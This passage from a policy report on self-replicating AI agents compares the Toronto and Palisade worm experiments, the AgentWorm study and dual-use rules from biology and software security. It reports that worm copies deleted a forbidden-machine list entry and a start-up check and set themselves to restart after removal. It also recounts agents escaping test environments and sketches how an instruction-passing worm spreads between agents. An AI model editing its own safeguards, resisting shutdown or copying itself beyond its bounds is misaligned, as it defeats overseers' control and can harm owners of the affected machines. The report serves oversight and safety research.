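Outside experts were less alarmed than the press. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, called the individual steps fairly standard intrusion work and thought criminals using AI agents were a more immediate danger than AI acting on its own. Copying the larger Qwen model, at about 119 gigabytes, might also lead to an agent's detection, although Palisade's researchers point out that companies that work with AI routinely transfer this much data.

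### The safeguards compared

The table sets out what each team reported about its precautions.

| | Toronto | Palisade |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Guidance from several university offices; comments from colleagues; academic peer review in progress at release | None mentioned |
| Where it ran | Simulated machines on the team's own servers, with no route to the internet | Mostly pairs of linked compartments on one server; one chain on four rented machines |
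| What limited it | Four barriers outside the worm's control; no features for hiding | One named target per copy; the researchers stopped the chain after three copies |
| Who knew beforehand | University officials and several Canadian government bodies | Nobody mentioned |
| What the team withheld | The code, the model's name and parts of the design | Nothing, as far as the paper shows |
| What the team released or planned to release | A redacted paper; later, the test network and vetted access to the worm | Code, prompts, set-up scripts, logs and a simulator |

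The Toronto group based its containment on the rule that "agent-controlled code must never be trusted to enforce its own sandbox". The worm ran inside simulated machines, and the computers hosting them blocked all traffic that the team had not expressly allowed. A stand-in for the internet supplied saved copies of software that the worm might need, and another set of rules cut the servers' own outgoing connections. The fourth barrier was a check meant to stop the worm from starting if somebody launched it on an ordinary computer by mistake. Monitoring programs watched these barriers and repaired settings that had changed.

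The researchers had put a list of forbidden machines in the worm's code as an extra precaution, but some copies found the list and removed from it the machine they were about to attack. On some machines, a faulty start-up check stopped new copies from running, and several times the parent copy read the error message, found the check and deleted it. No one had asked for either behaviour. The outer barriers held in both cases, but the worm could easily have removed a copy counter or expiry date stored in its code.

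In a more serious mishap, the researchers accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords in with the worm during one run. The copies shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, staff tried to shut down every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and produced a second wave. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their main results and described it in an appendix.

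That appendix may be the most useful part of the paper for anyone planning a response to an escape. The people cleaning up the network owned all 33 machines, knew where they were and had built the worm, but they still missed a copy. In two other runs, the worm had set a copy to restart if somebody stopped it, again without being told to.

A review after the experiments found a gap in the barriers that could have let a copy send one-way messages to a few services on the host computer. The team rated the problem as minor and recommended a different rule for future work. It also acknowledged that its host software had more parts that could be attacked than the stripped-down versions cloud companies use.

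Palisade's containment was much weaker. Most of its runs took place in compartments joined by a private link, but in some of these the agent could reach the internet, because it downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it across. The rented machines had public addresses and deliberate flaws, and the paper describes no barrier to outgoing connections. The copies seem to have kept to the planned route mainly because the agent's instructions named the next target.

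The agent stayed on its route, and the risk was probably small because the model was fairly weak and few machines on the internet could have run it. Still, the researchers' paper cites an earlier incident in which a Claude model escaped its test environment, and some of the AI Security Institute's agents went outside their test networks in July. Researchers who rely on an agent to stay on its route are assuming the behavior that such experiments are supposed to examine.

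The rented machines also added little to the science. Palisade reasonably wanted to show that the chain did not depend on the compartments used in its other runs. Four separate machines on a closed network would have shown this almost as well. Spreading them over three continents made the result more striking, but distance has little effect on how a file behaves.

### Who had a say

Guan and colleagues report that they sought guidance through a university process involving "appropriate offices" and disclosed the threat to several Canadian government bodies. On their lab's website, they describe these as national science, security and defence bodies, without naming them. The discussions influenced the containment, the plans for access and the decision about what to publish. The university had no procedure for this kind of research, so the team and the university had to devise one.

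It isn't clear how much power the reviewers had. The ethics statement describes guidance and notification, but does not say whether anyone could have refused permission or whether anyone approved the containment before the first run. Toronto's process was better than nothing, but a team that consults people voluntarily, unlike a laboratory that answers to a biosafety committee, can decide when to consult them and whether to take their advice.

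Some of the reviewers and sponsors also had interests of their own. Canada's defence research agency helped fund the work, as did the software company ServiceNow, which employs one of the co-authors. According to the paper, the researchers do not speak for the agency. Defence officials are sensible people to warn about a new kind of worm, but they might also see uses for one, so they are not ideal as the only government check on it.

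The outside commentary was less independent than it may have looked. *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, and *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) both quote David Lie, who reviewed the paper but was not part of the team. In the second article, Lie calls the work a "wake-up call". He is a professor at the team's university, and the team thanks him for his comments on the manuscript. His opinion is well informed, but it can't replace a review by people with no connection to the project.

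Palisade's paper has no ethics statement. The group thanks one person for help with red-teaming (looking for weaknesses as an attacker would) but doesn't explain what that person examined. It may have taken other advice that it didn't mention. Palisade posted the study on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so it did not have to satisfy the ethics reviewers of a conference such as USENIX Security, whose guidance the Toronto team followed.

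### When there is a developer to tell

Coordinated disclosure works best when somebody can fix the problem, as was the case in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study that first appeared in March. The researchers tested a worm that spreads among agents running on OpenClaw by passing on instructions, without moving any model weights. An agent that accepts the instructions stores them, acts on them and sends them to other agents.

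The worm completed this cycle in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. In relay tests, it passed through as many as five agents in a row. When each agent had to write out the instructions again, the wording became vaguer and less commanding with every copy, and the chains were shorter. Copying a model's weights does not degrade them in this way.

The researchers ran their tests on an isolated private network and reported the problem to OpenClaw's developers before submitting the paper. OpenClaw already included a setting that confines what an agent's tools can change, and turning it on reduced the worm's success rate to zero. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read had it turned on. Warnings written into an agent's instructions were much less effective, and the worm still succeeded in 37% of trials with the strictest set.

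Zhang and colleagues also projected how the worm might spread across 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others. Even if owners cleaned up half of the infected agents in every round, 37% to 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. The projection assumes that agents mix evenly and that the laboratory success rates hold elsewhere. The researchers expect real spread to be slower, since busy channels would dilute the worm's messages and people might notice them. The projection is more useful as an argument for changing the default setting than as a forecast.

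Neither Toronto nor Palisade had an obvious equivalent of OpenClaw's developers to warn, because the flaws in their test machines were already public or were common mistakes, and the models that could copy themselves were open-weight. Toronto warned the government, while Palisade warned everyone at once. Both are reasonable responses to a problem that no single company can patch. But Palisade could have notified cloud providers and security companies early with little downside, and those companies could have used the notice to look for the traffic that such copying creates.

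*AgentWorm* also shows how confusing release decisions can be when each team makes its own. In the ethics section, the researchers say they are withholding key parts of the attack and will agree the scope of any release with OpenClaw after a fix, but in the introduction they say a minimal implementation and the materials needed to reproduce the work are already open. Both statements may be true if the public version lacks the key parts, but a reader can't easily tell. The researchers also judged that they did not need an ethics board because the study involved no human subjects. They were probably right about the rule, but it leaves the same gap in oversight that a university's research committees leave for other software replicators.

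### Openness and misuse

The best reason to publish code is that others can check it. *SOCK* criticised early replication tests for not giving other researchers a version they could run. That criticism doesn't apply to Palisade, since anyone can inspect its logs, repeat its runs or try the same test on newer models. Toronto's results are much harder to check. Outsiders can spot a wrong percentage in the paper, but they don't have the worm and don't know which model drove it, so they can't look for mistakes in the code or find out whether another team would get similar results.

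It is unclear how much Palisade's release would help an attacker. The models and agent software were already public, Palisade had not tuned either for the task, and it had written the vulnerable targets itself. A skilled attacker would learn little from the release, but a less skilled one would get tested instructions, including several wordings that models refused at different rates.

The released files will also become more dangerous as models improve, even if nobody changes the files. The improvement Palisade measured in Claude Opus took only nine months. Files that do little harm with today's freely available models may do more with next year's, and by then nobody can withdraw them. Anyone deciding whether to publish this kind of code should therefore consider what it could do with better models than the ones in the experiment.

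The Toronto group had more to withhold. Guan and colleagues conclude that the software around a model limited earlier tests more than the model itself did. With their software, a 2025 model running on a single chip showed abilities that other evaluations had not found in models of that kind. Publishing that software would have given attackers the hardest part of the work. The team also left out anything that would help the worm hide, including possible improvements that would not have added to the evidence.

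The redactions are only partial, since the public paper still explains the general approach at some length. The main finding is also useful to attackers, who can learn from it that a small model is enough if they put enough effort into the rest of the system. Guan and colleagues answer that criminals and governments are probably doing similar work, so keeping quiet would be unethical. They may well be right, but researchers can say this about almost any dangerous result, and outsiders usually cannot check it.

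Warning the public is a good reason to publish the results, but it does not require publishing the code. The press covered both studies heavily and focused on what the agents had done. Euronews (2026) led with the Palisade researchers' statement that self-replication is "no longer hypothetical". The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* presents publication as defensive, and the Toronto researchers warned the public without releasing a working worm.

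Palisade's paper gives no reason for its openness. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* mentions press coverage of the group's earlier work and a member of Congress who cited it in a hearing, so reaching the public and politicians evidently matters to the group. Publishing code can help by giving sceptics something to test. The group also built a public simulator which, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, extrapolates to a world where agents spread as well as they did in the experiment. That is a large assumption, because the targets had no defences and the agents knew where to find them.

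Warnings can also overstate the danger. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told the New York Times that defending against such a worm would take "a perfectly secure system", but his team wrote on its website that even basic division of a network into separate parts would substantially limit the worm. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, told the Times that there is usually a meaningful gap between laboratory results and serious damage, partly because AI systems do odd things that set off alarms. He still expected the systems to improve and urged companies to patch as much as they can.

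Palisade could have kept most of the benefits with less risk. It could have published the test machines, the scoring and edited logs, and shared the self-spreading prompts and scripts only with researchers it had vetted. Other groups could then have tested their own agents on the same targets. The Toronto group plans a similar approach for its own test network and worm.

### Toronto's proposed standards

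Guan and colleagues recommend that experts review the containment of autonomous agents separately from the scientific merit of the work. The review would apply minimum requirements for network isolation, monitoring and a means of stopping the agents. They also want shared criteria for which details to leave out of a paper, and shared arrangements for giving vetted researchers those details. They suggest borrowing from dual-use review in biology and coordinated disclosure in software security.

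Separate review of containment is the strongest of these ideas. Someone who can judge whether a worm's attacks are new may know little about whether the host computer can contain it, and an exciting result can distract a reviewer from a weak barrier. But the recommendation does not specify when the review should happen. Ordinary peer review comes too late to prevent an escape, so the containment review would have to come before the first run, and again whenever the researchers switch to a stronger model or change what the agent can reach.

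An early review might have changed both projects. A reviewer could have asked Palisade why the chain needed public addresses. In Toronto, a reviewer might have found the gap in the host's rules or asked how staff would stop every copy at once. The team tried to end the password run by stopping the copies one by one, and missed one. A stop control on the host computers could have shut down all the simulated machines together, without anyone having to find each copy.

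Redaction is harder to standardise, because the danger of a detail depends on what else is public, how skilled the likely attackers are and how quickly models improve. A workable rule might be to judge each detail by what it would let an attacker do that they could not already do, both with current models and with models a year or two more advanced. By that test, the name of Toronto's model is probably less dangerous to release than its software. Releasing the name would help other scientists a good deal but would also save an attacker some trial and error.

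Vetted access also has a weakness, because the university loses control of the worm once a researcher elsewhere has a copy. The team could reduce this risk by keeping the worm on its own servers and letting visitors test their defences there. This would be slower and more expensive, and the university would have to pay for the chips. In June, the arrangements were still under discussion, including who would do the vetting and what recipients would have to agree to.

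Early reactions to the paper dealt mostly with the threat. Lie wanted more defenders to have access to the strongest AI models, and Lahav wanted faster patching. The AI Security Institute came to a similar view of containment after its incident in July.

The standards would most affect groups that already submit to some kind of review. Universities could require them of staff and conferences could require them of authors, but Palisade needed neither to run and publish its experiment. It did need to rent machines from three cloud companies, which could require customers to have a containment review before running self-copying agents. The companies would have to rely on customers to tell them about the copying or notice it themselves.

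## Do dual-use rules on publication and materials suit self-copying AI?

Dual-use rules suit self-copying AI best when they apply before an experiment begins, while a reviewer can still change what the researchers build. Rules on publication and materials suit it less well, because programmers may rediscover a withheld method within months, and the most important material for a self-copying agent, an open-weight model, is free to download.

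### Lists of agents and effects

The first general US policy on dual-use research in biology came out in March 2012. It singled out federally funded projects that used any of 15 pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and might produce any of seven effects. These effects include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which species it infects, and making it resistant to vaccines or drugs. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) lists all the agents and effects.

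When a project met both tests, the funding agency had to judge whether somebody could directly misuse the results. If so, the agency weighed the risks against the benefits, and the researchers had to write a plan to reduce the risks. If no plan was good enough, the agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their publications, or it could classify the work or refuse to fund it.

Few projects were likely to need oversight. Holtcamp describes two surveys by NIH investigators. One team screened 3,444 progress reports from 2009 and flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. The other screened 734 project registrations and flagged 1.6%, but on closer review found none whose results anyone could readily use to harm the public. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, argued that overseeing so small a share could not possibly bring science to a stop.

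### The bird flu papers

The policy appeared during a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

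The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert panel, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called this a non-binding recommendation, but the journals and the researchers agreed to it. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for getting the missing details to scientists who needed them.

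The plan was the hard part. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing the details on and no agency willing to do it. In February 2012, after a meeting at WHO, 22 scientists and health officials called for full publication.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, and that knowledge of the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to an attacker. They also doubted it would help surveillance much, since surveillance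 was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. The government sided with the majority in April, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*.

Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused work on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They had promised to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

*Should the New Flu Stay Secret, or Does Secrecy Kill?* (Zimmer, 2011) quotes the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists, whom a restricted list of readers would leave out. Ebright thought the two studies should never have taken place and that pathogen researchers would disregard the public interest if left to themselves. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had helped write an influential report on dual-use research, favoured voluntary restraint because no government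 can classify another country's research.

The dispute never really tested redaction, because the government didn't find a way to carry it out. The papers and the evidence also changed between the two votes. The dispute is better evidence for reviewing research early, since the viruses already existed by the time the board saw the papers, and the only question left was who could read about them.

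### From a funding pause to a ban

Laboratory accidents led to the next change. In 2014 US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the government paused funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. In 2017 the US health department replaced its part of the pause with a special review.

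Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes what he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Researchers should not build a pandemic pathogen that would be very unlikely to arise without them, because their laboratory would then be the main source of the danger. He reports that the special review handled only four projects in seven years. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Some may have misread the definition, and some may have worked at the same institution. Unless this explains the gap between the two figures, most of the research was escaping review.

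A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month Executive Order 14292 called for a replacement. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It keeps the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word but drops the list of agents. Work with any biological agent now counts if it could seriously harm society and either aims to produce one of the effects or has a substantial risk of doing so.

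The government will no longer fund such work. A project that only might produce a dangerous result needs a recommendation from a single outside review body, which is to answer within 90 days where practicable. The researchers' plan must show how they will avoid that result, whereas earlier plans could set out how to produce it safely. If a dangerous result seems possible during the work, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that violates the rules can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

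Much of this oversight system is still new or unfinished in December 2026. Universities have until mid-January to set up their own review committees, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have the new system running. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban, fearing it will stop work needed against future outbreaks. Even some people who want tighter rules find the wording too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

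The policy does not cover self-copying AI because it applies only to biological agents. It defines these broadly enough to include pieces of DNA that transfer themselves between bacteria, and the harms it lists include damage to equipment. It mostly exempts even purely computational biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will have officials monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

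### Vaccines that spread by themselves

Some biologists want to deliberately release a replicator called a transmissible vaccine. It is a mild virus, altered to carry a piece of a dangerous one, that would immunise animals as it spread among them. It could protect bats or apes that nobody can catch and inject.

In January 2022 Filippa Lentzos and colleagues warned in *Science* that norms against releasing self-spreading viruses were eroding. Virologists had long thought such viruses too unstable to be safe, and many would have opposed releasing them, according to the University of Cape Town's *Alarm sounded over self-spreading vaccine proposals* (2022). But the European Union, NIH and DARPA were now funding proposals involving them. According to King's College London's *Greater controls are needed to tackle potential risks from lab-made 'self-spreading' viruses* (2022), Lentzos's group said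 that no regulatory route existed for judging whether these viruses were safe, and that designers' ability to give a virus a fixed lifetime was untested.

The vaccine researchers Streicker, Bull and Nuismer (2022) replied in the same journal that March with *Self-spreading vaccines: Base policy on evidence*. All three then joined a larger group, which included critics, and the group agreed on conditions in *Developing transmissible vaccines for animal infectious diseases* (Streicker, Griffiths and colleagues). The group would use only viruses that infect a single species, and would return each one to the species it came from. They would exclude any virus that first had to be weakened, because it might evolve back, as the weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine has done after spreading from person to person. Tests would move from the laboratory to isolated sites such as islands, with the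 criteria for stopping published beforehand. The group knew of no such vaccine that anyone had released.

Supporters of transmissible vaccines argue partly that failure would be mild, because such a vaccine tends to lose its added genetic material as it spreads, leaving a virus the animals already carry. *Recombinant transmissible vaccines will be intrinsically contained despite the ability to superinfect* (Bull, Nuismer and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument. Self-copying AI has no comparable harmless ancestor to revert to. An agent sent out to repair computers could stop making repairs but keep copying itself, as an ordinary worm does.

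Streicker and colleagues would also avoid developing any animal-vaccine technique that could do harm if used in a human virus. That condition would be very strict for AI, since a method that helps a harmless agent install itself on machines whose owners consent will probably help a harmful one too. It would still let researchers measure how well agents copy themselves with the tools they already have.

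### Listing experiments of concern for AI

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes adapting the biologists' framework to language models. The framework's seven effects translate fairly well to self-copying AI. The table gives a rough translation, along with ordinary work that a carelessly written rule would also cover.

| Effect in the biological policy | Closest equivalent in self-copying AI | Ordinary work that looks similar |
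|---|---|---|
| More harmful consequences | Giving the agent a more damaging task | Letting an agent delete files |
| Defeating immunity or vaccines | Getting past patches and security software | Security testing for a client |
| Resisting treatment or detection | Restarting after removal, or hiding | Keeping a website up after crashes |
| More stability or transmissibility | Copies that last longer or succeed more often | Installing software on many servers |
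| New hosts | Running on new kinds of hardware | Compressing a model to fit a phone |
| More susceptible hosts | Weakening the security of other machines | Loosening settings for maintenance |
| Recreating an extinct agent | Rebuilding a worm that has died out | Studying old malware |

The 2012 policy left out ordinary biology by covering only research that involved a listed biological agent and could have a specified effect. A similar list of AI models would soon be out of date, because new ones appear every few weeks. A better test would be whether the project includes, or is trying to build, an AI agent that can set up a running copy of itself. Compressing a model for a phone would then need no review. Anthropic's test of whether a small model could install an AI model on unfamiliar hardware would probably need review, because it was part of a project on self-replication. So would the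 Toronto and Palisade experiments.

This list has a serious gap, because an AI developer can make a model much better at copying itself while trying to make it a better programmer. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus models in Palisade's replication tests rose sharply as the models became better at computer work in general, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to make them better at replicating. A virologist who makes a flu virus more transmissible, by contrast, usually knows it. A list of experiments can't cover unintended gains like these without covering most of AI development. The remedy is to test the finished model, which is closer to checking a product than to reviewing research.

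The No Blue Sky principle is also hard to apply to AI, because researchers can nearly always argue that somebody else will soon build the same agent, and they may be right. The principle is easier to apply to an agent's individual features. A team that wants to know whether an agent can spread doesn't need to invent a new way for it to hide. If nobody else is likely to invent one, the team would be creating a danger in order to study it.

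A funding ban like the one of July 2026 would suit AI badly. *RepliBench*, for example, tests whether a model can replicate, so a rule against seeking that result would stop much of the safety testing. The older approach, which allowed the work under an agreed plan, would suit AI better. The duty to stop and report within 24 hours would be easy to apply to AI, and it would help when agents copy themselves unexpectedly.

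### Privately funded work

The US policies are enforced mainly through federal funding. Epstein explains that the executive branch can't regulate privately funded and conducted research unless a law gives it the authority, and Congress has not passed one for this purpose. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes federal life-sciences money must also report its privately funded work of this kind every year, while one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures and is warned that refusing may affect its chances of getting federal money later.

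Conditions on government funding can probably reach most biologists who work with dangerous pathogens. In AI, the companies that own the strongest models pay for their own research, and a small non-profit like Palisade can run a striking experiment on rented machines. Conditions on government contracts might influence companies that sell to the government, but they would not affect Palisade.

Review before funding has worked on a small scale in AI. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a Stanford University programme that released certain AI grants only after applicants had discussed possible harms to society with a panel. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the applicants surveyed said the process had influenced the design of their project. They may have overstated its influence because their grants depended on the panel. But the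 programme shows that reviewers can ask about harm to outsiders without stopping research, at least where one funder controls the money.

A company would have more to lose from outside review, because the reviewers might need to see an unreleased model. The 2026 policy handles a similar problem in biology with non-disclosure agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Its ninety-day timetable is harder to copy, because Claude Opus went from nearly always failing Palisade's test to usually passing it in about nine months, and a review could be out of date by the time it was finished. Reviewers of AI research would do better to approve the barriers and the conditions for stopping, then review again whenever the model changes.

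### Coordinated disclosure and how long a secret lasts

In software security, the timing of publication is often settled by coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Researchers set deadlines because some makers would otherwise put off the fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days after the fix before publishing details, to give people time to install the fix. It allows seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, usually allows 45 days.

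The arrangement gets harder as more parties need to be told, because each one makes the secret harder to keep. In June 2017 researchers privately told the main chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of most modern processors. The repairs involved chip makers, operating systems, web browsers and cloud companies, who planned to announce them together on 9 January 2018. Outsiders worked out the problem from the public parts of the repair, and the news came out six days early. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team beforehand.

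The arrangement suits self-copying AI even less well, because often there is no flaw to repair. A model's ability to copy itself is a by-product of its skill with computers, and nobody can patch an open-weight model on other people's machines. When a particular program is at fault, as OpenClaw was, ordinary disclosure still works. Otherwise, those who could help are cloud companies, internet providers, security firms and the owners of badly secured machines, and most of those owners will never hear from a researcher.

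In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against adopting the customs of software security too readily. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because a patch can be quick and complete. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers can't assume this of AI, where the harm may fall on people and institutions that take much longer to adapt.

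The alternative is to leave out the dangerous details permanently, but others may reproduce the withheld work, as happened with the language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but released only a small version because it feared misuse. About six months later, in August, two recent graduates with a modest computing budget, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had built from the published description. They argued that others could do the same and that defenders needed such a model to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the full version in November.

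Withholding key details works better for a virus recipe than for the design of an AI agent. Rediscovering the missing part of a recipe takes a laboratory, materials and months of skilled work, and wrong guesses add to the delay. Someone trying to rediscover a way of organising an AI agent needs a computer and can have other agents test the possibilities. A stronger model may also work without the missing part. Toronto's withheld software made a weak model perform like a better one, so it will become less useful to an attacker as better models become free.

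In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone who wants to restrict open models should show how much risk the models add beyond that of existing tools. They found that most studies of misuse had not done this. This demand is fair, though the answer can change quickly when existing tools are also improving.

In AI, a redaction therefore works more like an embargo than a lasting secret, but the delay can still be very useful if somebody takes advantage of it. A team that withholds part of a self-copying agent should name the defenders it has told, say what it hopes they will do, and set a date for reviewing the decision. It also needs someone to manage access to the withheld part, which is where the bird flu redaction failed. Managing access may be easier with software, because visitors can use it without taking a copy.

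### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, so these companies are well placed to spot dangerous orders. After scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private organisations began looking for ways to prevent misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening software for voluntary use to the mid-2000s. The software compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms. The company also checks that the customer exists and has a plausible reason for the order.

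On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money must buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software tested by a government standards institute, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop DNA printers may run only jobs that approved software has authorised, apart from limited offline use.

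A privately funded buyer can still go to a supplier that screens nothing. Bills in both houses of Congress would close that gap, and one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers abroad, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

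### Checking who rents computing power

The nearest equivalent for AI is a check on people who rent computers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies verify their largest customers much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposed rule relied on presidential orders from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The 2021 order, which covers customer identification, remained in force, but the rule does not appear to have become final. Sanctions law still limits whom American cloud companies may serve, but otherwise they largely decide how much to check their customers.

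Both proposals targeted very large training runs. A self-copying agent needs a machine that can run a finished model, but it doesn't need to train one. For a model of the size that copied itself in Palisade's tests, that machine can be a single server with a suitable chip. A rule meant to catch such an agent would therefore have to cover millions of small customers.

Cloud companies also learn less from an order than DNA makers do. A DNA order contains the sequence, so the maker can see what the customer wants to build, whereas a server order contains a name, a payment card and a number of hours, but not what the customer will run. The company could inspect what runs on its machines, but customers pay partly for privacy, and an agent installing a copy of itself may look much like a customer installing software.

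Identity checks can still slow a replicator that pays for its own servers, as long as models fail them as they did in *RepliBench*. The effect depends on what share of its new copies start on rented servers. Suppose its reproduction number is 1.2. If half of the new copies start on rented servers, checks that stop four in five of those rentals would lower the number to 0.72, and the copies would die out. If only one in ten starts on a rented server, even perfect checks would leave the number at 1.08, and the copies would keep spreading. Both results assume that an agent refused a server doesn't hijack one instead.

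Customer checks by cloud companies would miss a hijacked server, whose real customer has already passed, and a television box, which has no cloud company behind it. Websites that distribute open-weight models could check who downloads them, but a copy can send its weights directly to the next machine. Another possibility, modelled on the rule for benchtop DNA machines, is a chip that blocks unauthorised work, but it would be much harder to design. A DNA machine can compare a sequence with a list of dangerous ones, while a chip running a language model does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is answering a letter or copying itself. Even if engineers solved that problem, the chips already in people's homes would still run whatever their owners or an intruder put on them.

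## Which rules on self-copying AI bind companies today?

No law in the European Union, the United States or China forbids a company to build or release an AI system that can copy itself. The EU comes closest by requiring developers of the largest models to assess the risk of losing control of them, and official guidance names self-replication as one way this could happen. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. Prominent scientists have asked for a much stricter rule, but since 2024 the leading AI companies have stopped treating replication as a separate threshold.

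### What scientists have asked for

AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 drew up 23 principles. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, but it does not specify the measures. According to *ACR 96* (2023), a California Legislature resolution on the principles, the signatories include 1,797 AI and robotics researchers.

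The word "designed" limits the principle considerably. The principle would cover the Toronto worm, which researchers built to spread, but it would not clearly cover a general-purpose model that can copy itself only because it is good with computers. Most models that have copied themselves in tests are of this second kind.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, went further in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people have expressly agreed to this and assist with it. The ban would also cover making new systems of similar or greater ability. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the signatories, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's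 highest prize.

A rule can prohibit the act of copying, prohibit the ability to copy, or require somebody's approval. A company breaks a ban on the act when its agent installs itself on a stranger's server, and a ban on the ability as soon as a test shows that the model could do this, even if no copy exists yet. An approval rule allows copying as long as a person has agreed.

The Beijing statement combines the last two awkwardly, because a model skilled enough to install software has that skill whether or not anyone has approved its use. A company that hosts its own model can block the skill until a person unlocks it, but nobody can do that for a model that anyone can download. The statement also doesn't specify whose approval counts. Palisade's researchers chose to start their chain of copies, so a human had approved it, but nobody assisted. Read literally, the statement's limit had already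 been breached by the open-weight model in that experiment.

Under the statement, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. The signatories also asked governments to register large models and to bar developers from world markets if their home countries lack adequate rules, but they had no power to impose any of these measures.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Its text names no specific red lines, though the campaign's website included self-replication among its examples. With less than four weeks left, no such agreement is in sight. In a narrower precedent, Xi Jinping publicly agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance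 from China* (2026) recounts. That promise was easier to make because each government commands its own weapons, whereas neither commands everyone who might run a self-copying agent.

### How Anthropic dropped its threshold

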